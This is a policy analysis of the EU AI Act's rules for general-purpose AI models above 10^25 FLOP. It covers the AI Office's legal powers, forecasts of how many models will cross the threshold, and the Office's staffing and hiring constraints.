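# The EU AI Office's capacity to supervise AI models trained above 10^25 FLOP

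## The 10^25 line and what the AI Office must do with the models above it

The European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024, and the rules take effect in stages. Most of the rules cover AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers the models inside those products. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission describes a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

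A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The company that places the model on the EU market is its provider, wherever that company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Some GPAI models carry heavier duties because they are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). The risks are of large-scale harm. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

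National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission has exclusive competence over GPAI models. It acts through the AI Office, which is part of its digital department, DG CONNECT. The Act uses both "the Commission" and "the AI Office", but in law they are the same body. In July 2026 a second regulation, the AI Omnibus, amended the Act. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and widens the Office's remit over certain other systems. It does not change the articles that classify GPAI models (51 and 52), bind their providers (53 and 55) and empower the Office to act against those providers (91 to 93 and 101).

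### Training compute and FLOP

A model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's computers adjust them step by step until the model's outputs fit the training data. Each step takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications on numbers with a decimal point. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over all of training is the model's training compute. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures a chip's speed.

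For language models, researchers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the Act's 10^25 line, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would cross that line. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a run at tens of millions of euros.

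### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 3(64), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models. Nobody can establish this without testing the model, so Article 51 presumes that any model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. "Cumulative" means that compute from separate stages of training is added together.

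Compute is a convenient stand-in for capability because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it has a model to test. How well it works changes over time, because the definition follows the frontier, meaning the highest capability available at a given time, while the threshold is fixed. When few models had reached 10^25 FLOP, the models above the threshold were much the same as the most advanced ones. A developer who trains a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 may be well behind the leaders, but the law still presumes that the model matches the most advanced models unless the developer can persuade the Commission that it poses no systemic risk.

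The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. The deadline can therefore fall long before training ends. *Recital 112*, a passage of the Act's preamble published by Mishcon de Reya, says that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute up front. A company that has reserved the chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP already knows that its model will exceed the threshold.

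Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If the arguments lack sufficient support, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as one with systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

Article 52 makes less allowance for older models. If the Commission designated a model by decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons. That right does not extend to a provider whose model was classified under the compute presumption. On the article's wording, such a provider makes its case at notification, when the model is most capable relative to the field, and has no express right to reopen the matter two years later.

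The Commission can also designate models below the line as systemic-risk models, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. It may also designate a model that presents systemic risks if the provider never notified the Commission. The Commission must publish a list of all systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

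### What providers owe

Every GPAI provider has a basic set of duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, whatever the size of its model. It must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
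- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models whose parameters are public are exempt from the two documentation duties. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so it does not apply above the line.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four further duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

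Neither article requires a provider to get the Office's approval before releasing a model. The provider tests the model, judges the results and puts it on the market. The Office can intervene before or after release if it sees reason to.

The duties are also broadly worded. An evaluation that reflects "the state of the art" could mean a week of automated tests or several months of expert work. The July 2025 Code of Practice supplies the missing detail. It is voluntary, and providers can use it to show they meet their duties under the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is the most prominent provider that has not signed.

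Signing the Code carries less legal weight than complying with a harmonised European standard, which creates a legal presumption that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. Complying with the Code creates no such presumption, and the preamble to the Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes its view.

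Signing does change how much scrutiny a provider faces. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate some other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission must then assess. Christoph adds that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information. Each refusal to sign therefore creates more work for both the company and the Office.

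### The Office's powers, in order of severity

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool for checking compliance and clearing up questions, and that it expects these to continue and perhaps intensify now that it has formal powers. The Act also allows a similar "structured dialogue" before each of the formal measures below except fines.

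The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf.

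The next step up is evaluation, in which the Office examines the model itself. *Article 92* allows this on two grounds, in both cases after the Office has consulted the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives. The first ground is that the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. The second is an investigation of systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, and here the article does not require the Office to request information first.

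Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the interfaces through which software calls a model) and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further and, on paper, allows about as much access to a model as an outsider can have. The Commission may request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the means to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It may require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, after checking their ties to providers over at least the preceding 12 months.

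*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The clause on compliance oddly refers to Articles 53 and 54 (the latter deals with the EU representatives of foreign providers) but omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The clause on mitigation does cover systemic risk, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Read literally, this means that the Office must complete an evaluation, probably the most laborious thing it can do, before it can order a provider to fix a dangerous model. The Office can order restriction or withdrawal without an evaluation if this is "necessary and appropriate",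 but these are drastic remedies for a problem such as a weak safeguard. In an emergency, the European Commission can also impose interim measures under its implementing regulation, which can include keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law.

Fines are the last resort. Article 101 caps them at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies once turnover passes 500 million euros. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than 9 billion euros. Imposing a fine takes some work because the European Commission's rules give the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and, on request, access to the file, which requires officials to check each document for business secrets.

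### When the duties and the powers took effect

Providers of new GPAI models have had to comply with their duties under the Act, including the duty to notify systemic-risk models, since 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. In the year between, according to Wilson Sonsini, it supported providers, received information from them and held compliance dialogues. Article 111, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring GPAI models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These older models must therefore comply by next summer, in addition to any that developers release in the meantime.

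### A fixed line and a single supervisor

In December 2024, the European Commission could still write that systemic-risk models came from "a handful of companies", though it added that this might change. Training runs keep growing, and the line stays at 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission uses its power to move it, so more models cross it every year. A model that has crossed does not drop out because better ones have appeared. For each model, the AI Office has to handle a notification, check documentation and follow up incident reports. It may also have to examine a rebuttal and eventually evaluate the model. No national authority shares this responsibility. The same articles apply to the most capable model in the world and to one that would have led the field three years ago.

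## How many models are above the line, and how fast the number grows

The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. It lists 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It has also identified 22 models that it believes are below the line but cannot confidently rule out. The newest entries, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's video model Veo 3, date from mid-2025, so the list is about a year and a half old.

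Twelve developers account for the 33 models. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu have two each, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the oil company Aramco have one each. Estimated training compute ranges from 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, about 46 times as much.

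To find candidates, Epoch reviewed the releases of companies known to have enough chips to train a model above the line. It then searched leaderboards for lesser-known models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the line, and looked through the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public repository. This method works well for famous models. It would miss a model that a company never announced, and probably also one that performed poorly despite using a lot of compute.

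The count of 33 is therefore a minimum, and it is out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and two successors before the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's capability data. None of these models is among the 33.

Any current figure is a rough extrapolation from earlier counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch counts of 24 models at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025. By the middle of 2025 there were 33, so the number was growing by about 18 a year. At that pace, there would be about 60 by now. The paper's median forecast, which allows for acceleration, is 77 by the end of 2026. A fair working estimate seems to be 60 to 80 publicly known models worldwide.

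### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

Few leading developers still publish their training compute. If a company discloses the number of parameters and the amount of training data, Epoch can apply the rule of thumb from the previous section. If it discloses the chips and the length of the run, Epoch multiplies the chips' total theoretical speed by that length and adjusts for how much of the speed the run probably achieved. For many models neither is available, and Epoch estimates compute from how well the model performs.

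This method is called benchmark imputation. Epoch collects the scores of models with known compute on standard exam-style tests, such as MMLU and GPQA, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test. To estimate the compute of a model whose compute is undisclosed, it converts the model's score on each test into compute using that test's curve, then takes the median. Because newer models get more out of each FLOP, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

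To check the method, Epoch hid the known compute of several models in turn and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a small model from a huge one, but unreliable near a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line, but imputation put it above the line at 1.5 × 10^25. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are both on the list with imputed values of 1.6 × 10^25, and an error of average size could mean that either took only about 7 × 10^24.

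Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which fits the imputed figure of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33 models. It put the video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Veo 2, from Google, above the line because users preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported training compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies have more chips than such training would need.

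Imputation also gets less useful over time. Epoch did not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. It also avoided imputation for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithms had improved since the reference models came out and the estimate would have been too high. Most new frontier models have both problems, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from a company's resources. In its wider database, *AI Models*, Epoch treats estimates labelled "speculative" as accurate only to within a factor of 30 in either direction.

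The AI Office has better information than Epoch, at least about models whose providers notify it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a notification should state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A company that estimates its own training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification. The Office can demand information if it doubts that estimate, but it has to decide which companies to ask by making the same sort of inference as Epoch, with the same sort of error.

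### A forecast to 2028

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI published the most detailed forecast of how many models will exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Rather than extrapolate the count itself, they projected how much computing power the world will use for AI, then worked out how many models of each size that would be enough to train.

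The starting point is the growth of all AI computation, including both training and the everyday running of models. Kumar and Manning had two estimates. Training compute in Epoch's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. A separate analysis of chip supply gave 3.4-fold, made up of a 2.25-fold annual increase in the available computing power and a 1.5-fold increase in the share of it that AI developers use. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one:

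(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

So total compute grows about 4.1-fold a year in the median case. They say openly that the weighting is subjective.

Kumar and Manning next assume that training released models takes 40% of total compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers, research experiments and other uses. Nobody outside the companies knows this split well. In an Epoch model they cite, training takes 90% of compute in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

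The forecast then divides the training budget among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models ten times as large consistently received roughly ten times as much compute in total. The forecast uses a range of 8 to 12.6 times. In 2023, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it took 90% of all training compute, and those in the next tenfold band down took nearly 9%.

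The last input is the share of the year's training compute that goes to the largest single run, which sets the upper end of the distribution. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, while Minerva, the largest model of 2022, took 15%. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning draw the share at random, mostly between 5% and 50%, and favour lower values because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale. The simulation fills each size band with models until it has used up that band's compute. They ran it 1,000 times and counted the models above each threshold.

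The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two results columns are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
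| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column shows the frontier-relative count, which has a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025. The 2024 figure is higher because Kumar and Manning fixed that year's largest run at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That was only about a tenth of the year's training compute, which left enough compute for many models of similar size. A threshold that moved with the frontier would therefore cover a fairly steady number of new models each year, which is its main advantage as a reform.

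Both results follow from the way the forecast divides up compute. If a size band gets ten times as much compute as the band below it, and each model in it costs ten times as much, the two bands hold about the same number of models. In the forecast that number is about 15 a year for each tenfold band. As an approximation, then:

new models above the line per year ≈ 15 × log10(largest run ÷ 10^25)

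If the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP, there is one tenfold band above the line and about 15 new models a year. At 10^27 FLOP, there are two bands and about 30 new models a year. The largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 0.6 of a band, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. The medians in the table fit this quite well, with 22 new models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48. The total number of models grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially.

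Even if the largest training run stopped growing, models would keep crossing the line at the same yearly rate. The largest run on public record is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. If the largest run stayed at that size, the formula would give about 25 new models a year. Slower growth in the largest run would reduce the number of new models coming to the AI Office, but the Office would still have to supervise the existing ones.

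### How the forecasts have held up

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% intervals. For 2023, the method gave a median of four models above 10^25 FLOP, which matched the actual count. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had set the method's main parameters using data from the same years. Later data are more informative. The forecast's median for the end of 2024 was 23 models, and Epoch counted 24. The low end of the interval for the end of 2025 was 32, and Epoch's list had passed that by the middle of the year. So far the forecast looks about right, and if anything the bottom of its range looks too low.

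Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a second forecast published a month later, focuses on 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's line. It projects the size of the largest training run from the money invested in it, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributes a projected number of notable models across smaller sizes, following the historical pattern. The median projection is 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

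Around that median Epoch sets out two other scenarios:

- In the conservative one, companies finish the computing clusters already under construction and then stop scaling up. Investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The count is about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030.
- In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. The largest cluster reaches $1 trillion by 2030, more than 50 models a year are near the frontier, and the count is about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

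The median scenario, with a $200 billion cluster by 2030, continues the historical trends. Epoch first assumed more investment in both the median and aggressive scenarios, but lowered it after finding that the training runs would need an implausible amount of electricity.

The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, at 24 and about 30 models above 10^26, but both rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. Epoch's backtest is the more demanding of the two because it predicted later years using only data up to a cutoff year. Its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 missed by an average of five models across four thresholds with a 2022 cutoff, and by 8.5 with a 2019 cutoff.

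Developments since then suggest that the number of models above 10^26 may be growing more slowly than the medians imply. Training compute for frontier language models had been growing about fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. If that trend had continued from Grok 4 in mid-2025, the largest runs would now be well above 10^27. Yet Grok 4 was still the largest known run in Epoch's 2026 summary. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to large companies putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training recipes before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. In Kumar and Manning's scheme, experiments use the part of the budget that produces no released models, so a shift towards them lowers the count.

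Companies may also have completed larger runs without disclosing them. The evidence is too thin to choose between these explanations. The difference has a fairly small effect on the number of models above the EU's line, because 10^25 is now far enough below the frontier that a company can cross it without a record-breaking run. By the approximation above, a largest run of 5 × 10^26 instead of 1.4 × 10^27 would mean about 25 new models in 2026 instead of 32.

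A bigger error in the other direction comes from counting only *notable* models, as both forecasts do, meaning those that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or users, cost over $1 million or have historical importance. Nearly every model at the frontier qualifies, but many models trained with less compute never enter the database. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, and only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. Epoch warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more at two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. The EU's line is now about 1.7 orders of magnitude below Grok 4, so the undercount is starting to matter for the models the Office is least likely to have heard of.

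Growth in the number of models above 10^23 FLOP gives some idea of how the number above 10^25 might grow. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* found only two models above 10^23 in 2020, and more than 40 came out in 2023 alone. By May 2025 there were 324. If the number above 10^25 followed the same course from four at the end of 2023, it would pass 300 by mid-2028, about the top of Kumar and Manning's range. That is probably too high, because a 10^25 FLOP run costs far more than a 10^23 one and fewer organisations can pay for it. Still, the comparison makes their median of 165 look low.

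### From all models to the supervised population

The AI Office supervises only models that are on the EU market and covered by the Act. Kumar and Manning say their totals are not a direct count of those models, and they list reasons why the number could be lower or higher. Three months later, the European Commission settled several of these questions in its guidelines. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

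**Models not offered in the EU.** The Act doesn't cover a model that a company trains and sells only in China. Five of the 33 models in Epoch's count come from Chinese companies or Aramco, and some of these may never have reached European customers. But the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include offering a model through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app, or uploading it to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it. The term also covers a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Counts made by outsiders don't include these internal models.

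A developer can avoid supervision by clearly and unequivocally excluding its model from the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The model still comes under supervision, but through a company that did not train it and may know little about how it was trained.

When Kumar and Manning wrote, it was unclear whether video generators counted as general-purpose models. The European Commission now presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or increasing the resolution of images, is exempt whatever its compute. Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 are therefore presumably among the models the AI Office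 supervises, if their compute is as high as Epoch believes. Their providers could still argue that a video model does not match the most advanced models and so poses no systemic risk.

Developers release far more models than they train from scratch. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release. OpenAI's seven releases could therefore legally count as anywhere between one and seven models, depending on how many pre-training runs produced them.

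Epoch counts models slightly differently from the Commission. Its list leaves out fine-tuned versions but has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although Epoch thinks o1 and o3 probably build on a base at least as capable as GPT-4o. If all three came from one training run, the Commission would count them as a single model. Epoch's projection is closer to the EU's approach and counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

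Counting variants as one model lowers the number of models much more than it lowers the amount of supervision. The European Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Seven releases from one training run would need only one notification, but each might bring new capabilities for the Office to consider.

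The same rule can bring in models that started below the line. If a provider's estimate before training is under 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission wants the provider to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life and to notify the Commission if later training will push the total over the line. A model with a pre-training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the line a year after release if its provider adds a large round of further training, and outsiders would have almost no way of noticing.

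**Models modified by other firms.** Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others have trained. Kumar and Manning worried that these might add to the total, perhaps even when a company only wrote software around a model. The Commission has mostly ruled this out. Its indicative rule is that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than almost any company has used to train a model of its own.

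If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a fallback of a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. For a Grok-sized model, that is one fiftieth of the normal requirement. Developers disclose so little that the lower figure could apply fairly often. Any modified model that exceeds it is itself presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects few such cases at present but says the number may grow.

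**Old and withdrawn models.** Nearly all the models on Epoch's list came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Some of the models will have been withdrawn by then. Once a company retires a model that runs only on its own servers, nobody can use it and there is little left to supervise. But people keep their copies of open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The European Commission counts a model's use, as well as its availability on the market, as part of its life, so it is hard to say when an open-weight model's life ends.

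The rule on variants also complicates the cutoff date. Under a literal reading, a version released in 2026 still counts as the old model, with the later deadline, if the first model from the same pre-training run reached the market in early 2025. Only the provider, and the Office if it asks, would know which releases this affects.

With these adjustments, a rough estimate for December 2026 starts from 60 to 80 models worldwide and subtracts about 35 that predate August 2025, leaving 25 to 45. After removing models not offered in the EU and releases that share a pre-training run, perhaps 20 to 40 must already comply in full. The median forecast has 40 more models crossing the line in 2027, and older models still on the market must also comply from August of that year. The number of supervised models would then probably at least double within twelve months.

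### Models, families and providers

The training-data summaries that all GPAI providers must publish allow an independent check on these figures. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, reports 39 summaries that the researchers found and about 20 more that they think should exist, excluding models whose providers have until 2027. That makes roughly 59 summaries due for models that reached the EU market in the year to August 2026. Only some of these models are above 10^25 FLOP, so an estimate of 20 to 40 systemic-risk models a few months later is at least plausible. The check is loose because AIAL may well have missed smaller providers.

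The search also showed how hard it is to decide what counts as one model. Google published a single summary for a broad family of models, although AIAL found significant differences in how the company trained them. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within the same family, often with important differences between them. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be legal if Sol builds on Luna, but AIAL could not tell, and it plans to treat such cases as separate models in future.

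The Act's duties attach to models and their providers, not to model families, which are a marketing category. The European Commission requires separate technical documentation and a separate, continuous assessment of systemic risks for each model. A provider may write one copyright policy for all its models and can reuse some safeguards across them. The Office's work therefore grows partly with the number of companies and partly with the number of models. The twelve developers on Epoch's list averaged nearly three models each by mid-2025, and OpenAI had eight.

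Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, which would make growth harder for the Office to handle than if new models came only from companies it already knows. China is the most likely source of these developers. AIAL names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei as companies with recent releases, and mentions reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is comparable to the larger American models. It found a training summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Companies that have trained above the line and put the weights in a public repository open to EU users have the same obligations to the AI Office as OpenAI and Google, but the Office may first have to find out who they are and whom to contact.

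The Office presumably has a much better count than any outsider. The European Commission says on its help site for the Act that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, but it gives no numbers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions when it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, so it must have a working idea of who they are. In early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify began, there was no sign of the public list that Article 52 requires, or of any figure for the notifications received.

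## The AI Office's staff, money and competing duties

Two of the AI Office's six units do most of the supervising. The AI Safety unit (A.3) deals with the risks of the most advanced models, and the AI Regulation and Compliance unit (A.2) covers the legal side of the whole Act. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the other four work on robotics and AI research, innovation policy, AI "for Societal Good" and AI in health. Published headcounts range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because some cover one unit, some two and some the whole office.

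### Headcount since 2024

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said in December 2024 that the AI Office had about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 were implementing the Act. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), he recalled a promise from a year earlier to add 80 staff for that job. He complained that the Office seemed to have spread its staff across all its activities, including international coordination.

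By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, Transformer reported in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It seems to have missed that target of about 160. Some months into 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. The Office's web page still listed "more than 125" in May 2026, presumably because nobody had updated it.

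The lower figures date from around the start of enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit, which evaluates models, at 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for the safety and compliance units together, which would leave about 35 for compliance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 in late September.

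It is unclear why Virkkunen's reply gave the safety unit "over 40" people when the July figure was 36. Some may have left, or she may have included trainees or national experts on loan. This small gap matters less than the mistake of counting only the 36 as the EU's enforcement staff, as some headlines did, or counting all 140 people in the Office as supervisors. The best figure for the people who enforce the Act is 71, about half the Office.

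The AI Office should gain more staff in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for that year, mainly in the same two units. The call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the 40 will be able to test a model. The posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

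Two other figures probably describe the same expansion. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, mentions 38 additional people. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gives 53, who would help centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The Commission may plan to make up the difference by moving existing staff.

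If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, an increase of a little over half. The number of systemic-risk models that must comply in full will probably at least double in the same period. If there are 20 to 40 such models today, as estimated earlier, the two units have roughly two to four people per model and would have one to three by the end of 2027. These ratios overstate the staff available to supervise each model, because the same people have a lot of other work.

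### Why hiring is slow

The AI Office's obvious hiring problem is pay. Transformer found that the Office's job advertisements offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who played a key role in the Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. The Commission sets pay by grade and previous experience, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, says these rigid scales leave little room to attract people from industry.

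The hiring procedure makes staffing harder. Candidates for the 2027 posts had to register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, and fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. The European Commission consults its list of applicants whenever a post falls vacant. The best matches may then have to take a computer-based multiple-choice test, followed by an interview, but the Commission doesn't have to offer them a job after either. If a post opens in late 2027, anyone who applied by the deadline will have waited more than a year by then.

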